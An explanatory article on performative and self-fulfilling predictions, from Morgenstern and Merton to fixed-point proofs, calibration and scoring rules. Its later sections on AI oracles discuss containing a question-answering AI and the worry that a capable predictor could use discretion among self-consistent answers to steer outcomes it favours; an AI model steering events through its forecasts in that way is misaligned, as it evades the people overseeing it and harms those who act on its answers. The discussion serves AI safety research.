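# Self-fulfilling predictions and performative prediction in predictive AI

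## What does it mean for a prediction to change what it predicts?

A performative prediction is a prediction that causally affects the outcome it is about. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that carries out an act, such as "I promise" (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). Forecasts about people, unlike forecasts of rain, can affect what they predict, because people may hear them and change their plans, or a bank or hospital may act on them and change people's circumstances. Social scientists argued for much of the twentieth century over whether such forecasts can be right at all, and since 2020 machine learning researchers have studied the same problem for predictive models. The problem also matters in AI safety, because some researchers hope that a very capable AI system would be less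 dangerous if it only made predictions.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give two everyday cases in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the machine-learning work. In the first, a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a certain video, so the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. This prediction is self-fulfilling, meaning that it is correct after its announcement has had its effect. In the second, a traffic service predicts that a certain road will be quiet, so drivers switch to that road and it fills up. This prediction is self-defeating because announcing it moves the outcome away from what was predicted.

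*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), by Netflix staff and academic colleagues, estimates how much recommendations change what people watch. It fits a model of viewers' choices to the records of two million users and checks it against an experiment that randomly varied what the homepage promoted. Recommending a title to the average user triples the chance that the user watches it. The paper also compares a user to whom the system recommends a title with an average user to whom it does not. Existing taste accounts for 51.3% of the difference in their viewing, the basic effect of display for 6.8%, and targeting, meaning the selection of users on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect, for the remaining 41.9%. The recommendation therefore causes roughly half of the difference, and the rest would exist without it. A platform that counted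 every play as a confirmed prediction would mistake the viewing it caused for evidence that its model predicts well. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) attributes to recommendations about 80% of the 97 billion hours that people watched on Netflix in the first half of 2026.

The evidence on traffic comes mostly from simulations. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg and colleagues, 2021) models two identical roads and drivers who tend to choose whichever road their app shows as faster. Traffic settles into an even split if the app's figures are current. If the figures lag, the road that looked faster when measured becomes more crowded, and drivers swing to the other. Past a critical delay, these swings grow until both roads jam. Withholding the information from some drivers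 can prevent this.

In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using actual route suggestions from Google Maps, TomTom and other services. When every driver followed the suggestions, the number of road segments in use fell by up to 14%. The suggested routes were based on typical traffic conditions and did not update as cars piled up, so the result shows how much route advice can change which roads drivers use, but not how often a live forecast proves wrong because drivers act on it.

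### Public predictions and the response function

A private prediction, such as a number that a forecaster writes down and locks in a drawer, has no effect on the event it predicts. A public prediction may change what happens because people hear it and can respond. This distinction goes back to a 1954 paper by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. It means that a forecaster who announces a prediction has to account for the effect of the announcement to get the outcome right, while one who keeps it private does not.

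The response function makes this exact. Write p for the announced probability of an event and f(p) for the probability that the event then has. A public prediction is right when f(p) = p, and a value of p with this property is a fixed point. (For quantities such as prices, p and f(p) stand for the announced and the resulting value.)

A graph of f has the announced probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right, so the fixed points are where the curve meets this diagonal. For tomorrow's rain, the curve is a flat line because announcing a probability does not change it, and the line crosses the diagonal once, at the true probability.

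Suppose a radio station announces the chance of a jam on the bypass at six o'clock. If it announces 0%, drivers crowd onto the bypass and the real chance is 90%. If it announces 100%, most of them stay away and the real chance is 10%. Suppose also that the real chance falls in a straight line between those ends, f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, where p is the announced chance. An announcement of 10% then produces an 82% chance of a jam, while an announcement of 50% produces a 50% chance. So one forecast can be accurate even when most defeat themselves. At least one must be accurate whenever the curve of real chance against announced chance has no jumps, because an unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right edge has to touch the diagonal, where the two chances are equal.

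Bank runs bend the curve the other way. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank, with readers deciding on that basis whether to withdraw their money. Their response function is

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This curve starts just above the diagonal, drops below it at 10%, rises above it at 60% and drops below it again at 90%. All three crossings are fixed points. Between them the forecast is wrong, though not by much. Announcing 30% leads to a run with probability 24.6%, and announcing 80% leads to one with probability 82.1%. The newspaper could accurately publish either 10% or 90%, but a run would be far more likely if it published 90%.

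The direction of the slope depends on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers" if they do the same. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, and depositors in a panic are trackers. Palacio-Vera also points out a practical obstacle that the picture of the square does not show. The curve depends on how much the public believes the forecaster, so each degree of credibility has its own fixed point. To hit the right one, a forecaster must know the whole mechanism, including their own reputation, so a correct public prediction may exist that no one is able to find.

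### How a prediction reaches its outcome

In the traffic and bank-run cases people read the forecast and react to it. That is one route, and it needs an audience.

A prediction can also affect the outcome through a decision-maker, even if the person it concerns never sees it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the machine-learning theory, gives the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default for a loan applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Keeping the score confidential does not make it a private prediction in the economists' sense, because it can still affect whether the applicant defaults.

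Whether a prediction makes its outcome more or less likely depends on how the decision-maker responds to it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, compare two hospital models. One predicts which patients will be readmitted soon after discharge. A high score can trigger follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. The other model predicts death. A high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction look accurate.

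People often make predictions solely to influence the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite American school districts that estimate each pupil's chance of graduating so that they can help the pupils with low scores. A district that did this well would make its own low forecasts wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, calls the influence of social predictions "a feature, not a bug" for this reason. This influence does make models harder to evaluate, because a forecast can prove wrong because it helped someone or right because it harmed them.

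The remaining route is through training data, because developers train the next model on records that include outcomes earlier predictions changed. If a high interest rate pushed a borrower into default, the default is recorded as another example of how similar borrowers behave. Loans that the bank refused leave no repayment history, as Fybish and Susnjak note, so the next model is trained only on applicants whom the previous one approved.

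Recommender systems have a similar feedback loop. They learn from what people watch, and because popular titles generate far more of this data, the systems tend to over-recommend them. Better inference can weaken this loop. Aridor and colleagues report an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025, in which one group used a frozen version of the recommender for 60 days while the other received every update. The updates shifted viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, with little change for the most obscure.

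One system's predictions can affect outcomes through all of these routes at once. The mathematics of f(p) is the same for all of them, but the remedies differ. For example, a forecaster can keep a number from the public, but this does not stop a bank from acting on it or address the data that the bank's action produces.

### Rewarding a forecaster for honesty

People who buy forecasts, or train models to produce them, can grade them with a scoring rule, which assigns a score based on the reported probabilities and what then happened. The rule is proper if forecasters get the highest score, on average, by reporting their true beliefs, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. This guarantee assumes that the report cannot affect the outcome.

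A standard example is the quadratic score:

score = 2 × (probability placed on what happened) − (sum of the squares of all the probabilities reported).

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and her score is twice the probability she reported for the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of both reported probabilities. If she reports 70% for rain and 30% for dry, the squares add up to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. She scores 1.40 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it rains and 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it does not, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. If she reports 90% for rain instead, she scores 0.98 if it rains and −0.62 if it does not, and her expected score drops to 0.50. If she reports 50%, she scores 0.50 either way. In general, with two possible outcomes, a forecaster who believes q and reports p lowers her expected score by 2(p − q)², so she maximizes it only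 by reporting q.

The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability placed on what happened, is also strictly proper. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models. Ordinary training of a predictive model therefore comes close to optimizing a proper score.

The rain calculation holds q constant while p varies. For a performative prediction, the forecaster's belief about the outcome depends on the report, so q is replaced by f(p), which changes with p. An honest report must then be redefined as a fixed point, meaning that it equals what the predictor believes will happen once the report is known. Oesterheld and colleagues adopt this standard because readers can rely on such a report when deciding what to do, whereas a report far from f(p) may give them almost no information. They also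 prove that proper scoring rules do not in general reward honest reports.

### An AI system that only answers questions

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes it as a way to restrain a potentially dangerous AI by cutting off every channel to the outside world except the one that carries its answers.

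The appeal of question-answering systems comes from a worry about systems that pursue goals. Staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable agent may do both whether or not its designers wanted it to. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives two reasons why a question-answering system looks safer. It affects the world only through its answers, and designers can build it without long-term goals. It would still be useful, since people could ask it about medicine or engineering and act on the answers themselves.

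Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) defend the proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They describe a system that estimates the probability of statements about the world, given a fixed body of data. Its training never rewards it for what happens after somebody uses its answers. They call such a predictor disinterested because it has no preference among the outcomes its predictions could bring about, and they distinguish forecasting what agents will do from being an agent that chooses its forecasts for their effects.

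People read an oracle's answers and act on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that even if the designers could build a perfect box with no leaks, the answers would still get out, because the box is meant to let them out. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* gives the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors and business partners lose confidence, and the company fails. The system only answered a question, and its answer was correct, but a prediction of survival might have been correct too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier statement of Bengio and colleagues' research programme, concedes that when several answers would each come true if given, even a purely predictive AI in effect chooses among them.

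Bengio and colleagues reply that influence of this kind need not give the predictor a motive. In their design, the predictor estimates what would follow from releasing each possible answer. A separate layer of software then picks among the self-consistent answers, those that would come true if released, using explicit rules that people can audit. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, accepts the aim but worries that a capable system could use any discretion over which answer to give to steer towards outcomes it favours. Heitzig does not want to remove the influence itself, since people consult an oracle because they want its answer to change what they do. The dispute is over who or what selects among the self-consistent answers, and whether training gives the predictor any reason to prefer one of them.

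## Can a published forecast about people still come true?

Oskar Morgenstern, the Austrian economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in a 1928 book that economic forecasting was impossible in principle. According to Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, Morgenstern thought that economic samples were too small and too mixed for statistical induction, and that the processes behind prices followed only loose laws. Better data or better theory might overcome those difficulties. But he also objected that once a forecast is public, consumers anticipate the event, and their reactions make the forecast false. This objection would apply even if the forecaster had perfect data.

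If a forecaster adjusts a forecast in advance to allow for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the adjusted forecast instead. When the radio station announces a 10% chance of a jam, the real chance is 82%. Announcing 82% brings it down to 24.4%, and announcing 24.4% sends it back up to 70.5%. Morgenstern compared forecasting to the duel between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each man has to guess what the other expects him to do.

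### Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy

Morgenstern assumed that people's reactions push the outcome away from the forecast. Twenty years later, the American sociologist Robert Merton described reactions that pull the outcome towards it. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an invented bank, the Last National, which is sound until a rumour of insolvency in 1932 leads its depositors to withdraw their money and ruin it. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. This is narrower than the idea of a fixed point, because it excludes forecasts that would have been right anyway.

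Merton thought such prophecies were dangerous because they leave behind what looks like evidence. The person who spread the rumour can point to the collapsed bank as proof of having been right. Merton used this idea to explain racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were shut out of the unions and many jobs took work from employers whose regular staff were on strike, and the unionists saw their belief confirmed. As evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking rather than the reverse, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where unions had since admitted Black workers.

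He gave a second racial example, about schooling. White officials believed that Black children were less able, spent less on their education, and then cited the small number of Black graduates as proof. In the review *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) doubts that this example fits the definition. A belief is self-fulfilling only if changing it would change the outcome, and Biggs suspects that the belief in inferiority was largely an excuse for hatred and fear. If so, officials who lost the belief might still have refused to pay for equal schools.

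The historical evidence on bank runs is also weaker than Merton's story suggests. Merton noted that an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929, but only 28 a year in the twelve years after the government began insuring deposits. He took this to prove that institutions can stop a self-fulfilling prophecy where telling people the truth would not. Biggs's review of later statistical work finds clear signs that runs hit sound banks. In the panic of 1893, for example, the banks that closed temporarily looked no different beforehand from those that stayed open. But banks that failed permanently in the 1930s, including in the Chicago panic of 1932 on which Merton based his story, were already in worse condition than those that survived. Runs on sound banks therefore probably explain only part of the fall in Merton's figures.

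Experiments show more directly that a false statement can bring about what it describes. In some, researchers chose pupils at random and told their teachers that these pupils had unusual promise. Biggs reports that, in the most favourable conditions, 63% of these pupils then scored above the other pupils' median on an IQ test. In another experiment, a music website showed users inverted download counts, so the least popular songs appeared the most popular. Downloads shifted towards the songs with inflated counts, although the very best songs gradually climbed back. These effects are limited. Outside experiments, teachers' expectations mostly match what pupils have already achieved, so there are fewer false beliefs to come true.

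### What makes a prediction reflexive?

Merton left self-defeating forecasts, which he called suicidal prophecies, to a footnote. The philosopher Karl Popper used one term, the "Oedipus effect", for both predictions that cause the event and predictions that prevent it. In the Greek myth, a prophecy that Oedipus will kill his father leads the father to abandon him as a baby, so Oedipus later kills him without recognising him. Biggs lists Popper's term among the later names for Merton's idea, but Popper meant it more broadly.

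In 1963 another philosopher, Roger Buck, tried to say exactly which predictions belong in this class, which he called reflexive. One of his examples is an economist who forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and switch land to other uses, so the glut never comes. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, sets out Buck's four conditions:

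- The prediction would have had a different truth value if it had stayed private instead of becoming public, or the reverse.
- Its being public or private was necessary for people to hold the beliefs that affected the outcome.
- People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
- Something about its publication or the effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected.

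The last condition fits modern predictive models poorly. A school district that scores pupils so it can help them expects to change their outcomes. If nobody finds that effect surprising, Buck's definition excludes the district's forecasts.

Buck's critics dropped most of these conditions. G. D. Romanos proposed in 1973 that a prediction is reflexive whenever the way someone words or spreads it helps make it true or false. Harel thinks this is too broad. Suppose a scholar's prediction of how many articles a group of journals will publish is one too high. If the scholar publishes the prediction as an article in one of those journals, the total rises by one and the prediction comes true, although nobody believed it or reacted to it. Harel wants a definition based on people's reactions, but the response function is the same under either definition.

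A more useful change was to put the definition in terms of probability. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones can win only if all ten tosses go his way, a chance of about one in a thousand. If a respected analyst publicly forecasts a win for Jones, 18 more people turn out to vote for him, and his chance rises above 99.9%. On a strict reading of the older definitions, this forecast is not self-fulfilling because it does not guarantee a different winner. Kopec counts any forecast whose announcement changes the probability of the event, and the response function measures that same change.

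Kopec then asks how strongly a successful forecast supports the theory behind it. Three voters, A, B and C, each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst's theory implies that A will vote for X, so she forecasts that X will win. If she keeps the forecast to herself, X wins with probability 3/4 if the theory is right about A and 1/4 if it is wrong. A win for X is fairly good evidence for the theory, because it is three times as likely if the theory is true. Now suppose she announces the forecast and B decides to vote for X as a result. X is certain to win if A votes for X and has an even chance otherwise, so the win is only twice as likely if the theory is true. In another of Kopec's cases the ratio falls to 3/4, so X's victory is evidence against the theory that predicted it. If the announcement alone guarantees the result, the ratio is 1 and the result is no evidence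 either way, which was Merton's worry about the collapsed bank.

The investor George Soros uses the word "reflexivity" for a similar idea, and Harel treats it as another name for the same phenomenon. Soros emphasizes a loop in which investors' beliefs move prices and the new prices change what investors believe. This loop can feed a boom for years, even if investors never announce their beliefs and nobody publishes a forecast. Reflexivity doesn't help answer Morgenstern's question, because it gives no condition under which a public forecast would be right.

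### The proof of 1954

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that a correct public forecast exists whenever the response function is continuous. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that for a single number this is just the intermediate value theorem from calculus. A short proof shows that the unbroken response curve must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

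Let f be continuous, with p and f(p) both between 0 and 1, and let g(p) = f(p) − p be the gap between outcome and forecast. The gap is f(0) ≥ 0 at p = 0 and f(1) − 1 ≤ 0 at p = 1. If either gap is zero, that forecast is correct. Otherwise the gap is positive at p = 0 and negative at p = 1.

Next, we check the gap at the midpoint. If it is zero, the midpoint is a fixed point. If it is positive, we keep the right half of the interval, and if it is negative, we keep the left half, so the gap is still positive at the left end and negative at the right end. Repeating this either finds a fixed point or shrinks the interval towards a single point p*. In the second case, because g is continuous, g(p*) is the limit of both the positive gaps at the left ends and the negative gaps at the right ends. The first limit can't be negative and the second can't be positive, so g(p*) = 0 and f(p*) = p*. Brouwer's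 fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

Elections, Simon's subject, provide an example. Suppose 48% of voters intend to support a candidate, but people like to back a winner, so each percentage point by which the published forecast falls short of 50% lowers her share by a fifth of a point. If a pollster publishes 48%, she will get 47.6%, but if the pollster publishes 47.5%, she will get exactly 47.5%. An accurate public forecast therefore exists, though it differs slightly from the accurate private forecast of 48%.

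The proof also shows that a correct forecast can exist even if repeated corrections never reach it. In the traffic example, the corrections converge on the correct forecast, 50%. If drivers reacted more strongly, so that f(p) = 1 − p, a forecaster who started at 10% would alternate between 10% and 90% forever, but a forecast of 50% would still be correct. A forecaster who knows f can find the correct forecast by solving f(p) = p directly, without making any corrections.

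A forecaster who knows f can locate a fixed point to within a tenth of a percentage point by halving the interval ten times, but f is hard to know. A forecaster who doesn't know it has to publish p and see how often the event follows. This takes many repetitions for each value of p, and nobody can rerun an election. Morgenstern's complaints about economic data are relevant here because a forecaster would need data to estimate the response. The work of 1954 refuted his claim that the public's reaction must falsify a forecast, but it did not make anyone able to forecast.

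The proof also does not show that the correct forecast is desirable. If a newspaper announces a 90% chance of a bank run, and the chance is 90% once people have reacted to the announcement, that forecast is a fixed point too.

### When the response jumps

Continuity is a stronger assumption than it looks, because institutions often act on cut-offs. Suppose a hospital gives extra care to every patient whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Suppose also that the patients are all alike, and that 90% of them die without the extra care and 20% die with it. The response function is then

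f(p) = 90% if p is 70% or less, and f(p) = 20% if p is above 70%.

No single forecast is right, because any forecast up to 70% leads to 90% mortality and any forecast above 70% leads to 20% mortality. The curve jumps from above the diagonal to below it at 70%, so the outcome never equals the forecast.

Retraining the model on new data makes its forecasts swing back and forth. A model trained on untreated patients predicts that 90% will die, so everyone gets extra care and 20% die. Retrained on those records, it predicts 20%, so nobody gets extra care and 90% die. The next model predicts 90% again. Each model is accurate for the patients it was trained on but badly wrong about the patients it is used on.

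Random forecasts offer a way out of a kind. Let the model give each patient a forecast just below 70% with probability 5/7 and just above 70% with probability 2/7. Two sevenths of the patients then receive extra care, and overall mortality is

5/7 × 90% + 2/7 × 20% = 70%.

The forecasts are all about 70%, and 70% of the patients die, so an auditor who rounds the forecasts to the nearest whole percentage will find that they match the death rate perfectly. Only an auditor who separates the forecasts at exactly 70% will notice that 90% of patients with forecasts just below that line die, compared with 20% of those just above it.

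Under this scheme, 490 of the 700 patients die. If the hospital treated everyone, 140 would die. The forecasts look accurate because the hospital, by acting on them, leaves exactly enough patients untreated to make them come true.

### Calibrated forecasts for any response

Perdomo proved in 2025 that random forecasts like the hospital's exist however people respond, even if their response jumps abruptly as the forecast changes, and that a forecaster can find them from data without knowing the response in advance.

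The standard he uses is a form of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens in 30% of the cases given a forecast of 30%, in 60% of those given 60%, and so on. Multicalibration requires this to hold within many groups of people as well as overall. Write x for what the forecaster knows about a person, p for the forecast and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster chooses a collection C of tests. Each test c gives a weight c(x, p) to every case, and the forecasts pass with tolerance ε if

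|average of c(x, p) × (y − p)| ≤ ε for every test c in C.

A test that weights everyone equally checks only that the average forecast matches the average outcome, which is the guarantee Perdomo finds in the 1954 papers. A test that counts only smokers over sixty checks for the same match within that group.

The forecasts come from online algorithms, which make one forecast at a time and learn from each outcome. Mathematicians designed these algorithms to work even against an adversary who sees every forecast before choosing the outcome. A population that reacts to forecasts is no harder to handle than this adversary, so the algorithms' guarantee still holds.

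One such algorithm, K29, does not need people's response to the forecast to be continuous. For each forecast p it might give next, it adds up its past errors, y − p, giving most weight to past cases that resemble the present one and received a forecast close to p. A positive total means that such forecasts have been too low, and a negative total means that they have been too high. The algorithm predicts a p at which the total is zero. If every total is positive, it predicts 1, and if every total is negative, it predicts 0. The intermediate value theorem again guarantees that one of these cases holds, but here it applies to a curve that the forecaster has built from its own record. The forecaster can make that curve continuous by choosing smooth weights, even if people's behaviour changes abruptly with the forecast.

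In the hospital, forecasts just below 70% turn out 20 percentage points too low, and those just above 70% turn out 50 points too high. The errors cancel when there are five of the lower forecasts for every two of the higher ones, which is the mixture worked out above.

To turn this into a finished predictor, Perdomo runs the algorithm for n rounds, keeps the n forecasting rules it used, and picks one of them at random for each new person. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test is then at most

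Regret(n)/n + 4√[(log |C| + log(1/δ))/n].

Here |C| is the number of tests and Regret(n) is a limit on the total error the algorithm can build up on any one of them. For the algorithms Perdomo uses, Regret(n) grows as the square root of n, so the bound shrinks as one over the square root of n, and four times as much data halves it. Earlier methods for finding models that fit the data they produce generally needed a smooth response, which ruled out cut-offs like the hospital's.

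The theorem does not address much of what worried Morgenstern. It requires many rounds in which people respond to forecasts in the same way, so it does not help with a single election or financial crisis, and people receive poor forecasts while the algorithm is learning. It also assumes that forecasts change outcomes but not the facts about people that the forecaster relies on. K29's guarantee covers only tests that vary smoothly with the forecast, which excludes the test that would expose the hospital's scheme by comparing patients just above 70% with those just below it.

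Perdomo gives an example in which forecasts pass every smooth test and are nearly useless. The forecaster knows nothing about individual cases. If it announces a probability of 50% or less, the event's actual probability is one percentage point higher than announced. If it announces more than 50%, the actual probability is one point lower, so no single forecast is right. But if the forecaster announces 50% half the time and slightly more than 50% the other half, its forecasts are one point too low half the time and one point too high the other half, and the errors cancel.

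These forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated, but they explain none of the variation in outcomes, because the forecast is always about 50% and the event happens about half the time. Their average squared error, the average of (y − p)², is about 0.25, which is close to the worst possible here. Announcing 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, and announcing 100% would make it happen 99% of the time. Either forecast would have an average squared error of only 0.01.

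Perdomo concludes that a good predictor in such settings must use its influence over outcomes, not just match them. Squared error is a poor guide to how to use that influence. In his example, it gives no reason to prefer a forecast of 0% to one of 100%, although the event almost never follows one and almost always follows the other. In the hospital, a forecaster who cared only about squared error would leave every patient without extra care. Forecasting exactly 70% for everyone triggers no extra care, and 90% of patients die, but the squared error is only 0.13. The random forecasts that send two patients in seven to extra care have a squared error of 0.21, and any single forecast high enough to get everyone extra care has an error above 0.41.

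## If several forecasts would come true, which one does a predictor give?

A forecaster who knows how people will respond can solve f(p) = p, where f(p) is the probability of the event once the forecast p is announced, but the equation may have several solutions. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so the newspaper would be right whether it announced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, and it needs a criterion other than accuracy to choose among them.

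A trivial detail can decide which forecast a predictor gives. Suppose the newspaper's software looks for a fixed point by repeated halving, as in the proof of the 1954 result. An announcement of 50% leads to a run with probability 47.6%, which is below the forecast, so the software keeps the lower half and ends at 10%. If the programmer had made the first cut at 70%, the result would have been 71.8%, which is above the forecast, so the software would have kept the upper part and ended at 90%. The position of the first cut is not a preference about banks, but it decides whether depositors read that a run is unlikely or almost certain.

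This problem arises only if people respond strongly to the forecast. Between two fixed points, the outcome rises by exactly as much as the forecast does, so the slope of f averages 1. If an extra percentage point on the forecast always adds less than a point to the outcome, there can't be a second fixed point.

### Correcting the last forecast

Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast, finds out how often runs follow it, and publishes that frequency as its next forecast. If it starts at 30%, its later forecasts are 24.6%, 19.5%, 15.5%, 12.7% and 11.2%, and they keep falling towards 10%. Forecasts that start anywhere between 10% and 60% also fall towards 10%, because the frequency of runs in that range is always lower than the forecast but never lower than 10%. Forecasts that start below 10% rise to 10%, and those that start above 60% end at 90%.

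The slope of f at each fixed point shows why the corrections never settle at 60%. Near a fixed point, each correction multiplies the remaining error by roughly the slope. The slope is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so errors shrink there. At 60% it is 1.225, so errors grow by more than a fifth each time. A forecast of 59% leads to 58.8%, and a forecast of 61% leads to 61.2%. Two newspapers that start with these forecasts therefore end up at 10% and 90%, and both final forecasts come true.

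The starting forecast matters much less when the response is linear and weak. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that if the slope is constant and between −1 and 1, there is one stable forecast and the effect of the starting point shrinks geometrically. In the traffic example, where the slope is −0.8, the gap between two stations' forecasts shrinks by a fifth with every correction.

Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2021), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, study which starting forecasts lead to which outcome when several are possible. In one of their examples, an event never happens if the model predicts 0% and always happens if it predicts 100%, so both forecasts are perfectly accurate. With the response curve they use, gradually correcting the forecast leads to 0% from any start below about 23% and to 100% from any start above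 it. A model that first predicted 30% would end up predicting 100%, and the event would then always happen.

### Training that treats the outcome as given

Developers usually train a model in small steps, each of which changes the forecast in the direction that would improve its score. If the model reports p and the event has probability q, its expected quadratic score is

2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − p² − (1 − p)².

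If we hold q fixed, the slope of this score with respect to p is 4(q − p). We replace q with f(p) only after taking the slope, which gives 4(f(p) − p). Training therefore raises the forecast if the event happens more often than forecast, lowers it if the event happens less often, and stops only at a fixed point, where f(p) = p.

The order of these two steps matters because holding q fixed leaves out the forecast's effect on the outcome. Programmers call holding q fixed in this way a stop-gradient, after a software command that treats a quantity as a constant when calculating slopes.

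Oesterheld and colleagues point out that training on observed outcomes can have the same effect as a stop-gradient, without an explicit command. The model makes a forecast, the run happens or doesn't, and the training step moves the forecast towards what happened. The step doesn't account for how a different forecast would have changed the outcome. These steps follow the stop-gradient slope when averaged over many outcomes.

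In the bank example, each step moves the forecast part of the way from p to f(p), so the forecast ends up where full corrections would take it, at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above. Because individual outcomes are random, a forecast that starts close to 60% may end up at either value. Small steps can also make a forecast settle when full corrections would not. If f(p) = 1 − p, full corrections from 10% never settle, but a forecaster who moves a quarter of the way each time goes from 10% to 30%, 40% and 45%, and approaches 50%.

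A learner that included its own influence in the slope could settle on a different forecast. In the example from Dong and colleagues, such a learner would go to 0% from any start below about 40%, while a learner that ignored its influence would do so only from starts below 23%. If both started at 30%, the event would never happen under the first learner and always happen under the second. The example doesn't settle whether real training produces predictors that exploit their influence.

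Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for learners judged by regret. Regret is the gap between the learner's total score and the score of a rival who knew the true probability each time, with both scored on the outcomes that the learner's forecasts produced. Under mild conditions, average regret goes to zero if and only if the average error of the forecasts does. The forecasts need not converge. A newspaper that published 10% one week and 90% the next would be right every week and have zero average regret, even though outcomes for depositors would differ greatly from week to week.

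Oesterheld and colleagues think that a system trained in these ways could be safer than one that maximizes its score, because it reports honestly and no goal guides its choice of fixed point. That is a good reason to worry less about the system's goals, but not to expect a good outcome, since an accidental start at 61% leads to the bank run just as surely as a deliberate choice would. Fybish and Susnjak similarly point out that repeated retraining may settle on a stable model that is neither the best available nor fair.

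### Choosing the forecast with the best score

Suppose instead that a predictor compares all three fixed points and picks the one with the highest expected score. At a fixed point, the forecast p equals the event's probability, so the expected quadratic score is p² + (1 − p)².

| Forecast of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 |
| 60% | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 |

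The 60% forecast scores lowest because its outcome is the hardest to guess. The other two tie, so the score doesn't favor a calm week over a bank run. A small change in the public's response would break the tie. For example, if the upper fixed point were at 95%, its score would be about 0.91, and the predictor would give that forecast, which would make a run almost certain.

Under every strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point that lies between two others scores lower than at least one of them. If a report stays the same while the true probability q changes, its expected score is q times the score if the event happens, plus 1 − q times the score if it doesn't. The graph of that score against q is therefore a straight line, and each possible report has its own line. Because the rule is proper, honestly reporting q gets the highest expected score at each q, so the graph of the honest score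 runs along the top of all the lines. This makes it convex, meaning that it bends upwards, so over any interval it is highest at one of the ends. A fixed point is an honest report, so the best-scoring one is always the lowest or the highest. With more than two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best-scoring fixed point is never a weighted average of the others.

The newspaper could break the tie in favour of the 10% forecast by adding 0.1 to the predictor's score whenever no run occurs. The rule would still be proper, because the bonus doesn't depend on the report. The 10% forecast would then score 0.91 on average and the 90% forecast 0.83. But the bonus would give the predictor a direct stake in what happens to the bank, which building a system that only answers questions was meant to avoid.

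### Predictors that do not model themselves

A predictor with a detailed model of its readers could work out f and deliberately solve for a fixed point. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, describes several ways in which a predictor could reach a fixed point even if its designers made it unaware of itself.

In one case, the predictor believes only that some forecaster exists whose predictions always come true. This could be itself, seen from outside, or another system. Suppose it drafts a story of the coming week in which that forecaster announces a 30% chance of a bank run, depositors react, and the chance becomes 24.6%. This contradicts the belief that the forecaster is always right, so the predictor changes the announcement to 24.6% and works out the reaction again. It repeats this until the announced chance and the resulting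 chance match, at 10%. These are the same corrections the newspaper made, but the predictor makes them without publishing anything.

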